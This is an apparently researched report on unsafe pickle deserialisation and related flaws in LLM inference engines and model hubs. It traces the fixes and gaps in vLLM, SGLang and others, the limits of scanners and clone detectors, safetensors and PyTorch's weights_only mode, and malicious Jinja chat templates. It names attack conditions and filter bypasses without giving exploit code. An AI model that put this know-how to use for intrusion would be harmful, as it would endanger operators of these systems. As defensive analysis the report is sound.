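vLLM's developers dealt with the flaw by replacing the engine core that contained it. They had already made a new core, called V1, the default, and Oligo counts this as vLLM's fix. The code in vLLM's *serial utils* decodes V1's messages with msgpack and refuses pickled objects unless the operator has turned on an option with "insecure" in its name. In later documentation, vLLM still describes a msgpack layer between the API server and the engine core. Most users therefore got a safer design without doing anything, but anyone who had switched back to the old core kept the flaw until version 0.10.0. To protect other internal traffic, vLLM tells operators to block all incoming connections except those to the API server's port.

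SGLang's maintainers acknowledged Oligo's analysis, but their fixes were still incomplete in November 2025. Microsoft had not fixed Sarathi-Serve at all by then. Oligo describes it as a research framework, so it may have few users outside laboratories.

| Project | Response | Effect on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | JSON in place of pickle, October 2024 | Removed |
| Modular Max Server | Msgpack in place of pickle, June 2025 | Removed |
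| vLLM | New engine core as the default, using msgpack | Removed by default, but still in the old core until 0.10.0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | HMAC on messages, May 2025 | Guarded |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes by November 2025, and a move to msgpack under way by July 2026 | Still present in July 2026 |
| Sarathi-Serve | No fix by November 2025 | Still present at that date |

None of these fixes protected the users of any other project. In October 2026, two years after Meta's repair, researchers disclosed a similar flaw in LMCache, a tool that stores an inference engine's intermediate results for reuse. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that an attacker could run code remotely without an account if the operator had put LMCache's multiprocess server on a reachable address, and that no fix existed. A fix seems to have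 followed soon after, since OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a vulnerability record from 16 October, lists versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6 as vulnerable.

### SGLang's flaws in 2026

SGLang shows how hard it can be to fix even one project completely. Between 12 March and 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published four notes describing 13 flaws in SGLang, eight of which involved unsafe deserialisation.

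| CERT/CC note | Where the unsafe deserialisation was | Other flaws | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU#665416, 12 March | Multimodal message broker, encoder receiver, crash-replay script | None | None at first, then version 0.5.10 |
| VU#777338, 18 May | Multimodal scheduler, custom logit processors | One that let an attacker write files | None at publication |
| VU#326070, 16 July | Backup system for models split into "experts" | None | None at publication |
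| VU#281278, 30 July | Adapter loading, weight updates | Four, including one that let an attacker copy the model's weights | None at publication |

On 4 February, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the two network flaws described in the March note and reported them to SGLang and CERT/CC. CERT/CC invited SGLang's maintainers to join the case, wrote to them directly and asked CISA for help, but got no reply. CERT/CC then wrote a patch that made the multimodal broker accept connections only from its own machine. SGLang already had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it and listened on every address. The patch also switched messages to msgpack but kept pickle as a fallback, so Orca considered only the address change an effective barrier to remote attacks. SGLang's maintainers had not adopted the patch when Orca published its account.

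Publicity worked better than private contact. On 19 March, a week after CERT/CC published its first note, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026) proposed a repair for all three flaws. It used SafeUnpickler, a filter already in SGLang that checks the classes and functions a pickle tries to load against lists of permitted and forbidden ones.

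One maintainer asked how much this would slow things down. zwang86 measured a delay of 300 to 500 billionths of a second per message, which is tiny compared with the time a model takes to answer. The maintainer thought the CVE entries overstated the danger, because inference services usually run on private networks, but was willing to accept the change.

A second maintainer objected that attackers could get round the filter however carefully the developers wrote its lists, and that extending them would become "a game of cat and mouse". The maintainer and zwang86 discussed msgpack and HMAC instead. Msgpack doesn't support tensors, the arrays of numbers that models work with, so different components would need different conversions. HMAC would leave the messages as they were, but SGLang would have to create keys and give them to every sender and receiver. zwang86 preferred msgpack because it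 removed the cause, while the maintainer preferred HMAC because it could also protect other places where SGLang sent pickled objects.

They agreed to use SafeUnpickler only for the crash-replay script, which has to read existing pickle files, and to leave the two network flaws for later changes. SGLang merged the reduced version on 27 March and released 0.5.10 on 5 April. CERT/CC then updated its note to say that 0.5.10 addressed all three flaws. The note cites this pull request, which by then covered only the script. SGLang's developers may have fixed the network flaws separately in the nine days before the release, but the pull request doesn't show that they did.

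On 30 April an SGLang developer found that a merge on one development branch had accidentally dropped 137 lines from a file, including the new safe-loading function that fixed the script. The main branch still had the function. Git, which developers use to combine their changes, had not warned that the missing lines included a security fix.

CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), published in May, includes CVE-2026-7301, an unsafe unpickling call in the multimodal scheduler. zwang86's first draft had replaced one such call in that scheduler's file, but the call was restored when the change was cut down. This was probably the same call. The developers had already identified the place that needed a repair, although SafeUnpickler would not have been a complete one.

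CERT/CC says this scheduler listens on all of a machine's addresses by default. But Antiproof, the company that reported the flaw, lists it in *three rces in sglang* as exploitable when the operator has started the server with a setting that opens it to all addresses. If Antiproof is right, fewer installations were at risk than CERT/CC's description suggests.

The other unsafe call in the May note loads custom logit processors, small pieces of code that adjust the scores a model gives to possible next words. SGLang leaves this feature off by default, but Antiproof points out that SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving the popular models DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

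The second maintainer's warning about the filter proved correct. CVE-2026-15969, one of the flaws CERT/CC published on 30 July, lets an attacker run code by getting past SafeUnpickler's incomplete list of forbidden functions. The March fix for the crash-replay script relies on the same filter, although an attack on the script is much less likely.

### Why the same flaw kept appearing

When Orca examined SGLang, it found more than 20 calls to pickle's loading function across different modules. Fixing one call left the others unchanged. Orca also notes that different people maintained the two modules with network flaws, so their fixes might arrive at different times.

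Some of the flawed code was new. SGLang's developers added the multimodal module on 5 November 2025, the same month that Oligo published its ShadowMQ report, and wrote it with the old method of passing messages. Other flawed calls were older, but researchers hadn't reported them yet. Antiproof traces the logit-processor flaw back to version 0.4.1.post7, which SGLang released in January 2025. Repeated reports can therefore look like a flaw returning when researchers are partly just finding older mistakes one by one.

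A busy team also has a reasonable excuse to put this work off if it believes that inference servers run on private networks, which may be true of most installations. But each new module adds a connection that is safe only on a private network, and the developers can't check how their users have set up their networks.

During the March discussion, zwang86 added a warning about pickle to SGLang's guide for contributors, which recommends msgpack or JSON. This may prevent new mistakes, but fixing old code takes more work. By July, SGLang's maintainers had begun to rebuild their messaging around msgpack, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). SGLang still used pickle between its processes by default, and CERT/CC advised users to turn off the setting that controlled this, SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC. CERT/CC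 reported the same default two weeks later, in its note of 30 July.

### SGLang in December 2026

The package record of SGLang (2026) lists seven releases between 30 July and 30 October, ending with version 0.5.23. Some of these may have fixed the July flaws, but CERT/CC's note lists no fixed version and was last revised on the day it came out. An operator who relied on the note would not know which release to install.

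SGLang's documentation doesn't settle the matter. *Environment variables*, as it stood on 3 December, describes hundreds of settings and refers to a version 1.0, but omits the setting that controls pickle. The developers may have removed that setting, changed its default or never documented it. The page lists a "message-queue broadcaster", which is on by default and shares data between processes through memory. Its name resembles that of the vLLM component behind ShadowMQ, but the page doesn't explain how the broadcaster encodes its messages.

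In December, the cautious course was therefore to turn off the pickle setting explicitly, if the installed version still had it, and to keep SGLang's internal connections on an isolated network. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes an unrelated flaw, which turning off the setting would not fix, that lets a remote attacker run Python code in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. CERT/CC had recommended version 0.5.10 in April, so users who updated to it to fix the March flaws received a new one. Version 0.5.22 came out on the day OffSeq published the record, so the range doesn't prove that 0.5.23 is safe.

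### Why package lists miss copied code

The tools that companies use to find vulnerable software mostly compare names and version numbers. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes software bills of materials and related scanners as effective at checking the dependency files developers have saved with a project. This is a large job for PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, where one in five releases in 2025 was associated with a vulnerability scoring 7.0 or higher.

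An adapted file has no package name or version of its own. SGLang's package page credits vLLM and five other projects: "We learned the design and reused code from the following projects". It also lists nearly 80 packages that SGLang needs, including Outlines and FlashInfer, two of the credited projects. vLLM is not on that list because SGLang doesn't install it. A scanner would find pyzmq, which worked as intended, but nothing on the list would lead it to the vLLM advisory that described the actual flaw in SGLang.

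Even if the scanner had a record of the connection, it couldn't use the version numbers in vLLM's advisory, because SGLang numbers its releases differently. A person would have to find out which version of the file SGLang's developers copied and what they have changed since.

SPDX, one of the most widely used formats for software bills of materials, can record more than package names, including the origin of a single file or part of a file. But developers rarely record where they copied code from, so a tool that builds the list automatically will usually have no origin to enter.

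A project may also depend on a library and contain its own copy of some of that library's code. For one operation on AMD chips, SGLang can use either AITER's version of a module or its own vendored copy, and it normally uses its own. An operator who updated AITER to fix that module could still be running SGLang's copy, while the scanner correctly reported that AITER was up to date.

### Searching for the code itself

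Clone detectors avoid this problem by comparing code directly. VUDDY, a tool from 2017, removes comments and spacing from each function, replaces the names of variables, parameters, data types and called functions with standard placeholders, and turns the result into a short fingerprint. It then compares that fingerprint with those of functions known to be vulnerable. Renaming the variables in a copied function doesn't hide it, and comparing fingerprints is fast enough to search very large collections of code. But if a developer adds one line to the function, the fingerprint changes and VUDDY misses the copy.

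MOVERY, published in 2022, handles edited code better. It compares the vulnerable function with the corrected one to find the lines that matter, then searches for functions that still have the vulnerable lines and lack the correction. V1SCAN (2023) combines code comparison with version numbers. It identifies which parts of a library a project has reused, so it can drop a warning if the project left out the faulty part or has already repaired it.

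These tools were developed for C and C++, while the ShadowMQ flaws are in Python. The methods could be adapted to Python, but a search for ShadowMQ's two unsafe lines would still return many harmless matches. A tool that replaces function names with placeholders may also treat the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function as the same if the fix only changes which function is called, as it might in a switch from pickle to JSON.

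MOVERY's approach also needs a corrected version for comparison. vLLM's maintainers chose not to correct the old engine core, so their repair has no obvious pair of functions to compare. The danger also may not be visible in the function that unpickles the message. SGLang's multimodal broker would have been safe from remote attackers if it had accepted connections only from its own machine, and another project could set the address it listens on in a different file.

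A clone detector also doesn't look for independent mistakes, and the flaw in KTransformers seems to be one. Dong and colleagues' search for variants suits that case better, although it missed most of the known flaws in their test.

### How often do fixes fail?

The largest study of fixes in this kind of software, *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers 529 vulnerabilities reported in 75 projects between January 2023 and October 2024. Fixes were available for 300 of them (56.7%). After reading the code changes and the discussions around them, the researchers judged 24 of the fixes (8%) ineffective. These 24 led to 34 further vulnerabilities.

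This happened in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning experiments. It had a check to keep users from deleting files outside a permitted folder, but the check failed to recognise some ways of writing a file's location. The developers changed it, and a researcher found another way of writing the location that got past it. It also happened in llama_index, where a feature ran Python code that a language model had written. The developers blocked code containing certain patterns, and someone then found harmful code that didn't contain them. SGLang's filter has the same weakness, since the developers have to anticipate every dangerous case and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

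Nearly half of the 58 vulnerabilities in these chains of failed fixes and recurrences are mistakes with file locations, and about a quarter are code or command injection. None is listed as a deserialisation flaw. This is only weak evidence that deserialisation flaws are easy to fix properly, because SGLang's problems with its filter came after the study's data ended.

The 8% is probably too low. Wang and colleagues could recognise many failures only because somebody had tested the fix and reported the result, and few people test fixes for obscure flaws. The figure also covers only repeated flaws within the projects studied. If a fix worked in one project but a copy of the old code remained in another, the fix would still count as a success.

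Flaws seem more likely to get a fix when they are in libraries that many projects declare as dependencies. Liu and colleagues studied packages used by open language models and found that only 3.1% of the known vulnerabilities had no fix. The two studies cover projects and flaws selected in different ways, so the gap between 3.1% and 43.3% may overstate the difference. Still, the pattern fits Log4j, where the fix came quickly but spread slowly.

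Liu and colleagues also found that the median vulnerability had been in its package for 56.2 months before anyone disclosed it. Developers who copied the code during those years would have copied the flaw too, with no advisory to check. By the time one appeared, they might well have forgotten where the code came from.

### When separate copies help

Separate code has some advantages when a flaw is found. Meta replaced pickle in Llama Stack about seven months before vLLM's advisory came out, without having to wait for anyone else. Modular had probably taken some of its code from vLLM and SGLang, but it finished moving to msgpack while SGLang's fixes were still incomplete. If Modular had depended on SGLang as a library, it would have had to wait for a fix, replace the library or maintain its own patch.

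A team with its own copy can also choose a repair that suits its product. Nvidia could add keys to TensorRT-LLM without having to persuade vLLM's maintainers. The team can also act when the upstream maintainers decide against a fix. vLLM's maintainers left their old engine core unrepaired, but a project that had adapted the same file might have had many users who relied on its copy.

When projects write separate fixes, a faulty one also does less damage. Suppose each fix has an 8% chance of failing, as in Wang and colleagues' study, and six projects each write one independently. The chance that at least one fails is about 39%. A single upstream fix would have only an 8% chance of failing, but if it failed, all six projects would still be vulnerable, as some Log4j users were after installing 2.15.0. SGLang's faulty filter, by contrast, caused no known problem for TensorRT-LLM or Llama Stack.

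Some copies may not be vulnerable. A developer who adapts a file might leave out the network feature or use the code only between processes on one machine. Even the ShadowMQ projects differed enough that an attack written for one would often need changes to work on another, whereas the same text could trigger Log4Shell in many unrelated products.

These advantages depend on each team knowing about the flaw and having time to fix it. A large company with a security department can benefit from its independence, but a small team may be better off with a library that somebody else maintains. Teams can also copy fixes from each other. In the March discussion, the SGLang maintainer who favoured HMAC linked to Nvidia's messaging code in TensorRT-LLM and suggested that SGLang do something similar.

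## Can code and files shipped with a model be repaired in place?

When SGLang's developers fix a flaw, they publish a new version. A model's publisher can also replace a faulty file, but may have considered the model finished once it was uploaded and moved on to the next one. If publishers rarely repair their files, flaws in those files could outlast flaws in any inference engine.

How much in-place repair matters depends on where the flaw is. If it is in custom model code, someone has to edit the Python. An honest publisher's weight file usually contains no mistake to fix, but some formats, such as pickle, let a dishonest publisher include instructions that the model loader will carry out. A safer loader protects its users from every old file at once, while a safer format protects only people who use the new file.

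### Custom model code on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories with custom code on five model hubs. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) contained custom code. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. Two small collections, PyTorch Hub with 26 repositories and OpenMMLab with 16, relied entirely on custom code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PyTorch Hub's loading function downloads a repository and runs its code. The paper found no documented security measures for PyTorch Hub.

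A share of 1.74% probably understates how many people run custom code, since the repositories include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. The practice has also grown, from a few dozen new repositories a month on Hugging Face in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. But the researchers counted any repository that had a "custom code" tag or a Python file with one of several standard names, so some may contain unused leftover files. When they traced which files could run while a model loads, they kept 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files collected across the hubs.

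They then ran four automatic tools on those files. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for risky patterns in source code, and YARA looks for traces of malware.

| Tool | Hugging Face repositories with a warning | Most common warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | Use of Python's "assert" statement (78% of warnings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | Use of the NumPy library inside PyTorch code (42%) |
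| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparing a secret in a way that could leak it through timing (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | A file format for 3D graphics (83%) |

These are warning signs, and most of them look minor. An assert statement stops a program if an assumption the programmer made is false, which is seldom a security problem. Nearly all the YARA matches identified a file format or a reference to a virtual machine, and none of the common matches was evidence of an attack.

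Some of Semgrep's other warnings are more worrying. It reported 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code and 494 uses of eval, a Python function that runs text as code. Whether these are dangerous depends on where the data comes from. If a model's code unpickles a file from its own repository, the publisher gains nothing, because the user has already agreed to run the publisher's Python. The code is dangerous if it unpickles data that a third party can supply, and the counts don't show how many of the warnings involve such data.

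Nobody knows how many of the 36,697 repositories contain a flaw that an attacker could use, so nobody can calculate what share of such flaws publishers have repaired.

### How old code survives a repair

When a publisher corrects a mistake in a model's Python file, Hugging Face stores the change as a new revision of the repository. Users who request the model by name normally get the newest revision, which includes the correction. Users who have pinned the model to an earlier revision, to guard against malicious changes, keep the mistake.

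Java developers who named an exact version of Log4j had the same problem, but a scanner could compare their version number with an advisory. Hugging Face has no official version numbers for models, so a user who has pinned a model has to watch the repository, read each change and decide whether to update the pin. This is a lot to ask of someone who chose custom code only because the model wouldn't run without it.

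Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions about the options for trusting remote code. Some developers confused these options with pinning, and thought that choosing a revision also gave permission to run its code, or that giving permission also chose a revision. Others avoided the trust option by forking the repository or by downloading the files and editing them. This creates a private copy that no later repair will reach, in addition to any copies in local caches.

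Old material also survives in fine-tuned models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scanner had flagged as unsafe. Other people had fine-tuned 136 of these into 419 new models, and the scanner had also flagged 43 of the new ones. One flagged sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four of them had moved to the safetensors format. The others kept the older PyTorch format, and nobody had scanned most of them.

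This study traces the spread of flagged models but doesn't trace fixes, and even its evidence of spread needs careful interpretation. Fine-tuning normally produces a new weight file, so a descendant can use the old format without containing anything harmful from its parent. A flag also isn't proof of an attack. The flagged model that appeared most often in other people's code was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for testing.

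It is even less clear whether repairs to custom code reach a model's descendants. A descendant's repository may hold its own copy of the Python files, or its configuration may point back to the original repository. A repair to the original would reach the descendant only if the configuration points back without naming an old revision. No study seems to have counted how many descendants copy the files and how many point back.

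Nguyen and colleagues also found 21,313 references to flagged models in 5,040 GitHub repositories. Developers often passed the model's name straight to a loading function, and the researchers found no sign that any of the Python code they analysed checked where a model came from. They rightly treat this as a danger, but it also means that a project that requests a model by name, without pinning a version, will receive the publisher's repair with its next fresh download. Some of the GitHub projects also produced container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. If an image includes the model's files, those files stay as they were when the image was built.

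### What the change histories show

Many research groups keep their code on GitHub and publish the trained models on Hugging Face, so a correction can appear on one site and not the other. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the GitHub and Hugging Face histories of 325 model families, which contained 904 models in total. A family is all the models that come from one GitHub repository.

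The researchers sorted the families into eight patterns. In the most common, "Disperse" (39.4%), activity on the two sites overlapped little and delays were long, often because work continued on one site after it had stopped on the other. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to reach Hugging Face.

The researchers measured when people were active on each site and did not follow any particular change from one to the other. This average therefore can't be read as the time a fix takes to reach users, or compared with the 308 days it took for the number of Java libraries affected by Log4j to fall by half. Two unrelated edits in the same fortnight could look like coordination, and a security fix that never reached Hugging Face would be left out of the average. Much of the code on GitHub is also for training, which people who only run the model don't need.

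The histories show how a model's Hugging Face repository can fall behind its GitHub repository. One developer created a Hugging Face repository for an Indonesian language model in June 2020 and did not update it until late September. In July and August, the project's GitHub repository received corrected model names, a new training script and changes to the base model in the code. When work on Hugging Face resumed, only a few of these updates appeared there, mainly configuration and weight files. None of the changes the researchers list was a security fix, but a security fix could have been left out in the same way.

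Users may not notice a repair when it arrives. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 52,227 language models, found 148 different naming practices. Publishers had not mentioned 40.87% of the changes to weight files in either the model's name or its documentation. Some names included version numbers, but what the researchers called major versions did not differ significantly from minor ones in the kinds of change they contained. The name would therefore tell a user who had pinned a version very little about whether an update mattered.

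The same study traced all 52,227 models to just 299 base models. A mistake in the code of a popular base model could therefore spread to thousands of models derived from it, and a good repair could in principle help as many.

In *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 235,128 commits from about 50,000 Hugging Face models by type of change. The most common types concerned training set-up, output data and project information. Only 466 commits added a dependency and 457 removed one, about 0.2% each.

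Updating or removing a library is one way to deal with a known flaw, so these low numbers fit the claim that publishers seldom make security repairs. They also fit the finding that few repositories of open language models had ever accepted a change to deal with a vulnerable package. But most repositories hold only weights and a configuration file, so they have no dependencies to change. The researchers' counts of edited files are also weak evidence of maintenance, because they seem to include the first upload. Across 380,000 models, the researchers recorded 381,570 edits to a settings file found in most repositories, or about one per model. The 137,669 edits they recorded to the usual PyTorch weight file may therefore include many first uploads.

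To test this properly, an investigator would start with a known flaw in some custom model code, record when the publisher fixed it, check every fork and descendant for the fix, and find out how many users had pinned the old revision. He and colleagues did something like this for ordinary open-source code by following copies of files with known flaws. No published study appears to have done it for models.

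### Most publishers ignored a ready-made fix

The closest thing to such a test is Hugging Face's attempt to replace pickle. In September 2022 it released safetensors, a file format that holds a short header and a long list of numbers, but no functions or description of the model's architecture.

Hugging Face also built a tool that converts existing PyTorch weights to safetensors. Anyone can give it the address of a public repository, including somebody else's. The tool then opens a pull request with the converted file, which the owner only has to accept. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) collected 43,596 of these pull requests and found that most developers ignored them.

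This is the best evidence that files on a hub are hard to repair in place, because someone else had already converted them. Leaving the converted file unused isn't quite the same as ignoring a security fix, since the old file still worked and the owner may have seen the new one as a convenience or been wary of a file they hadn't made. Casey and colleagues also report that some developers had loading errors or worse performance after converting. Still, the tool had some effect, as many of the repositories that adopted safetensors did so through an automatic conversion.

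Accepting the pull request doesn't remove the old file, because the tool adds the new one next to it. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that publishers often keep the pickle version to support older software. In March 2025 they examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and about 44.9% still contained a pickle file.

People downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month. That total does not show how many pickle files were opened, because 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, which loaders such as vLLM's use when they can. The other 400 million or so matter more, because they were from repositories that had only pickle files. These repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel, which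 had left their old files as they were.

Safetensors also does not protect users from malicious custom code. The format does not store the model's architecture, so the code for it has to come from a library or the model's repository. A model with safe weights can still require the user to run Python code from an unknown author.

### Making old files safer to load

Loaders can restrict what a model file is able to run, even if its publisher never changes it, and this is the strongest reply to the worry about old files. PyTorch does this with a loading mode called weights_only, which allows a pickle file to use only a short list of functions and classes that ordinary models need. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. PyTorch introduced the mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6, according to Kellas and colleagues.

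A user with a recent PyTorch can therefore open a file from an abandoned repository with much less risk, even though nobody has changed the file. Many projects declare PyTorch as a dependency, so the protection spreads the way a Log4j fix does. Pinned versions and slow updates can delay it, but it doesn't depend on thousands of publishers fixing their files.

The restricted mode can't open every pickle file. Kellas and colleagues inspected the files in 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that wasn't on PyTorch's allowed list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Users can add functions to the list, but then they have to judge which ones are safe.

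Some libraries switch the restriction off to avoid the complaints. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, did this because flair's own models need functions that PyTorch doesn't allow. People who load a model through flair may assume that PyTorch's default is protecting them. The remaining safeguard is Hugging Face's scanner, which warned of suspicious contents in one flair model with over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues read the file's operations and flair's source code and concluded that the model was harmless. Few users would do that much work, so most have to either ignore the warning or give up the model. Engines can also weaken the protection. For example, the flaws published in July 2026 included an unsafe loading fallback in SGLang (CVE-2026-15976).

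The restricted mode also had a serious flaw. CVE-2025-32434, which became public in 2025, allowed a malicious file to run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even when the user had turned the restriction on. It affected people who had chosen the safer option before it became the default. This one mistake in a shared loader made a huge number of files dangerous again, but version 2.6 fixed it without a change to any of them. In this respect, PyTorch resembles Log4j more closely than the ShadowMQ engines do.

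Kellas and colleagues propose a more flexible loader called PickleBall. It analyses the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions the library's models should need, and allows only those, rather than using one list for everybody. The researchers tried it on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some of which they or others had made for testing. PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, while PyTorch's restricted mode loaded 22% fewer. It added about 2.6% to the loading time.

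That still leaves a fifth of the harmless models unusable, and 84 malicious files are a small sample of what attackers might try. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could look for ways to misuse the functions PickleBall allows. Even so, the results suggest that most old pickle files could become reasonably safe without their publishers' help.

### Moving model code into a library

A loader can't protect users from custom model code in this way, because the model won't work unless the code runs. The loader could limit the damage by running the code in isolation, but Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the five hubs fully isolated code that runs during loading.

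The more common solution is for a library to take over the code. Once Hugging Face's Transformers library, or an engine such as vLLM, has its own class for an architecture, users no longer need the Python in the model's repository. The library's maintainers can then fix a flaw in the class in their next release. The fix also covers fine-tuned descendants whose configuration names the same architecture. The old Python file may remain on the hub for years, but it does no harm to people whose loader ignores it.

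Developers also have practical reasons to want a model's code in the official library. In the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, some asked maintainers to add it so they could leave the trust option off. Some benchmarks and leaderboards forbid the option, and some hosting services make it hard to use.

But a library's maintainers have to write or review code for each architecture, and they are unlikely to do so for a model with a few dozen users. If they adapt the publisher's code, they may copy its mistakes, although one library release could then correct them for everyone. A script written before the library supported the model may also still enable trust_remote_code, which, depending on the loader, may load the repository's old code instead of the library's.

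Custom code can also stop working because it expects a different version of Transformers, and Siddiq and colleagues found many complaints about this. A team with such a model has good reason to stay on an old release of the library, but will then miss fixes for everything else in it. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories use an architecture that Transformers now includes, or how many of their users still run the repository's version.

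### Chat templates as a test

Two flaws in the handling of chat templates are examples of faults in the loader. A language model receives a conversation as one piece of text, and a chat template defines how to combine the messages into that text. Publishers write these templates in Jinja, a small language that allows conditions and loops as well as plain text. GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, stores the template in the same file as the weights. So a GGUF file can contain code that a program will run, even though the format doesn't use pickle.

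Jinja has a sandboxed mode, which restricts what a template can do, and an ordinary mode for templates that the programmer trusts. The developers of llama-cpp-python chose the ordinary mode for templates from model files. A carefully written template could then run code on the user's machine, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail*. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as vulnerable and 0.2.72 as fixed.

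Two years later, SGLang turned out to have the same flaw in its reranking feature, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026, without a patch, after the maintainers did not respond. It recommended Jinja's sandboxed mode. SGLang merged that change on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. CERT/CC last revised its note two days before the merge, so the note still describes the flaw as unpatched. MITRE's record links to SGLang's change.

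In both cases the developers fixed the loader and did not change the model files. Asking publishers to correct their templates would not have helped, because honest templates had no flaw and malicious ones would come from the attacker. Once users installed the fix, it protected them from this kind of template in any GGUF file, whether the file was made before or after the fix.

However, each fix protected only the users of one loader. For almost two years after the llama-cpp-python fix became public, at least some SGLang releases rendered templates without a sandbox. No public evidence links the two pieces of code. Independent mistakes seem more likely than copying, because both teams called an ordinary Jinja function that worked as intended, much as Llama Stack's developers called recv_pyobj. The Hacker News (2026) puts the two flaws in the same class and reports that vLLM's developers fixed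 a less severe problem in the same area (CVE-2025-61620, scored 6.5) in late 2025.

Standard tests of a loader may miss this kind of flaw, because a file with a malicious template can be well formed. It loads without an error and does harm later, when the program uses the template. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, fed automatically altered GGUF files to a loader for 24 hours, making more than 12 million attempts, and saw no crashes. This is reassuring about damaged or malformed files, which had caused the llama.cpp flaws of 2024, but not about malicious templates.

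For chat templates, then, the risk comes from old copies of the loader. Someone who still runs llama-cpp-python 0.2.71, perhaps inside a desktop program that bundles it, can be attacked through a newly uploaded GGUF file.

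## How exposed and how exploited are the flawed systems?

A flaw can be present in thousands of systems and do little harm if attackers can't reach those systems or have nothing to gain from them. Log4Shell was unusually easy to reach. Most flaws in inference engines are harder to reach, but the machines running these engines often hold more worth stealing.

### What an attacker has to reach

An attacker could use Log4Shell against almost any vulnerable program that logged text they had chosen. Most programs on the internet accept text from strangers, and they sometimes pass it to other systems. An online shop, for example, might send a customer's name to an invoicing system on a private network. If an attacker entered malicious text as their name and the invoicing system logged it with a vulnerable version of Log4j, the attack would reach a machine the attacker could not connect to directly.

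To exploit a ShadowMQ flaw, an attacker has to get a message into a channel that the engine's developers meant only for its own processes. Many engine flaws also depend on an optional feature, such as splitting a model across several machines in vLLM or running the RPC server in llama.cpp. Even when the feature is on, a firewall may block the attacker's connection.

Each condition reduces the number of systems at risk. Suppose 10,000 servers run a flawed engine, one in ten uses the affected feature, and one in twenty of those accepts connections from outside. An outsider could attack 50 of them. These numbers are invented, and the conditions may be related. For example, an operator who spreads a model over several rented machines has to let them connect to each other, and may open the port to everyone by mistake.

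Attackers can reach some engine flaws without access to an internal port, such as vLLM's video flaw, which they could reach through the public API. That flaw is much closer to Log4Shell, because a firewall that allows custom
requests will also allow an attacker's.

A private network also protects a system less than it seems to. Ray, a framework for spreading Python and AI work over many machines, had a flaw that an attacker could exploit through a developer's web browser, according to GajShield's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*. The developer only had to visit a malicious website, and the attacker didn't need to connect to the private network where Ray was running. An intruder who has taken over one machine on a network can also try to connect to internal ports on the others.

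### Four years of attacks on Log4Shell

People began looking for vulnerable systems on the day Apache disclosed Log4Shell. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) analysed two months of traffic from four monitoring points on two continents and found that scanning, or sending similar probes to many addresses, peaked about a week after disclosure. Some of the scanners were researchers counting vulnerable systems, so the early traffic overstates the number of attackers.

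In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had exploited Log4j less than experts had predicted, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The enormous repair effort may partly explain this. But the Board had only seven months of evidence and warned that the event was not over.

*A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) provides a much longer record. A network telescope is a block of internet addresses with no services behind them, so almost anyone who contacts it is scanning or has made a mistake. This one has 209 addresses in India. It accepts connections and records what arrives, but runs no software that an attacker could take over.

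Between December 2021 and October 2025, the telescope recorded 704,407 connections containing Log4Shell attempts, from 5,404 source addresses. The busiest year was 2023, followed by 2025. People were still trying to exploit the flaw almost four years after Apache released a fix.

But the totals depend heavily on a few very active machines. Six addresses in Poland made about 95% of the attempts in 2023, which was more than half of the total for the whole period, and 24 addresses in Germany made 98.7% of the attempts in 2025. One person with a few rented servers could produce such a peak, so the later peaks don't show that more people were attacking. Only roughly 500 of the telescope's about 7 million daily connections, or one in 14,000, contained a Log4Shell attempt.

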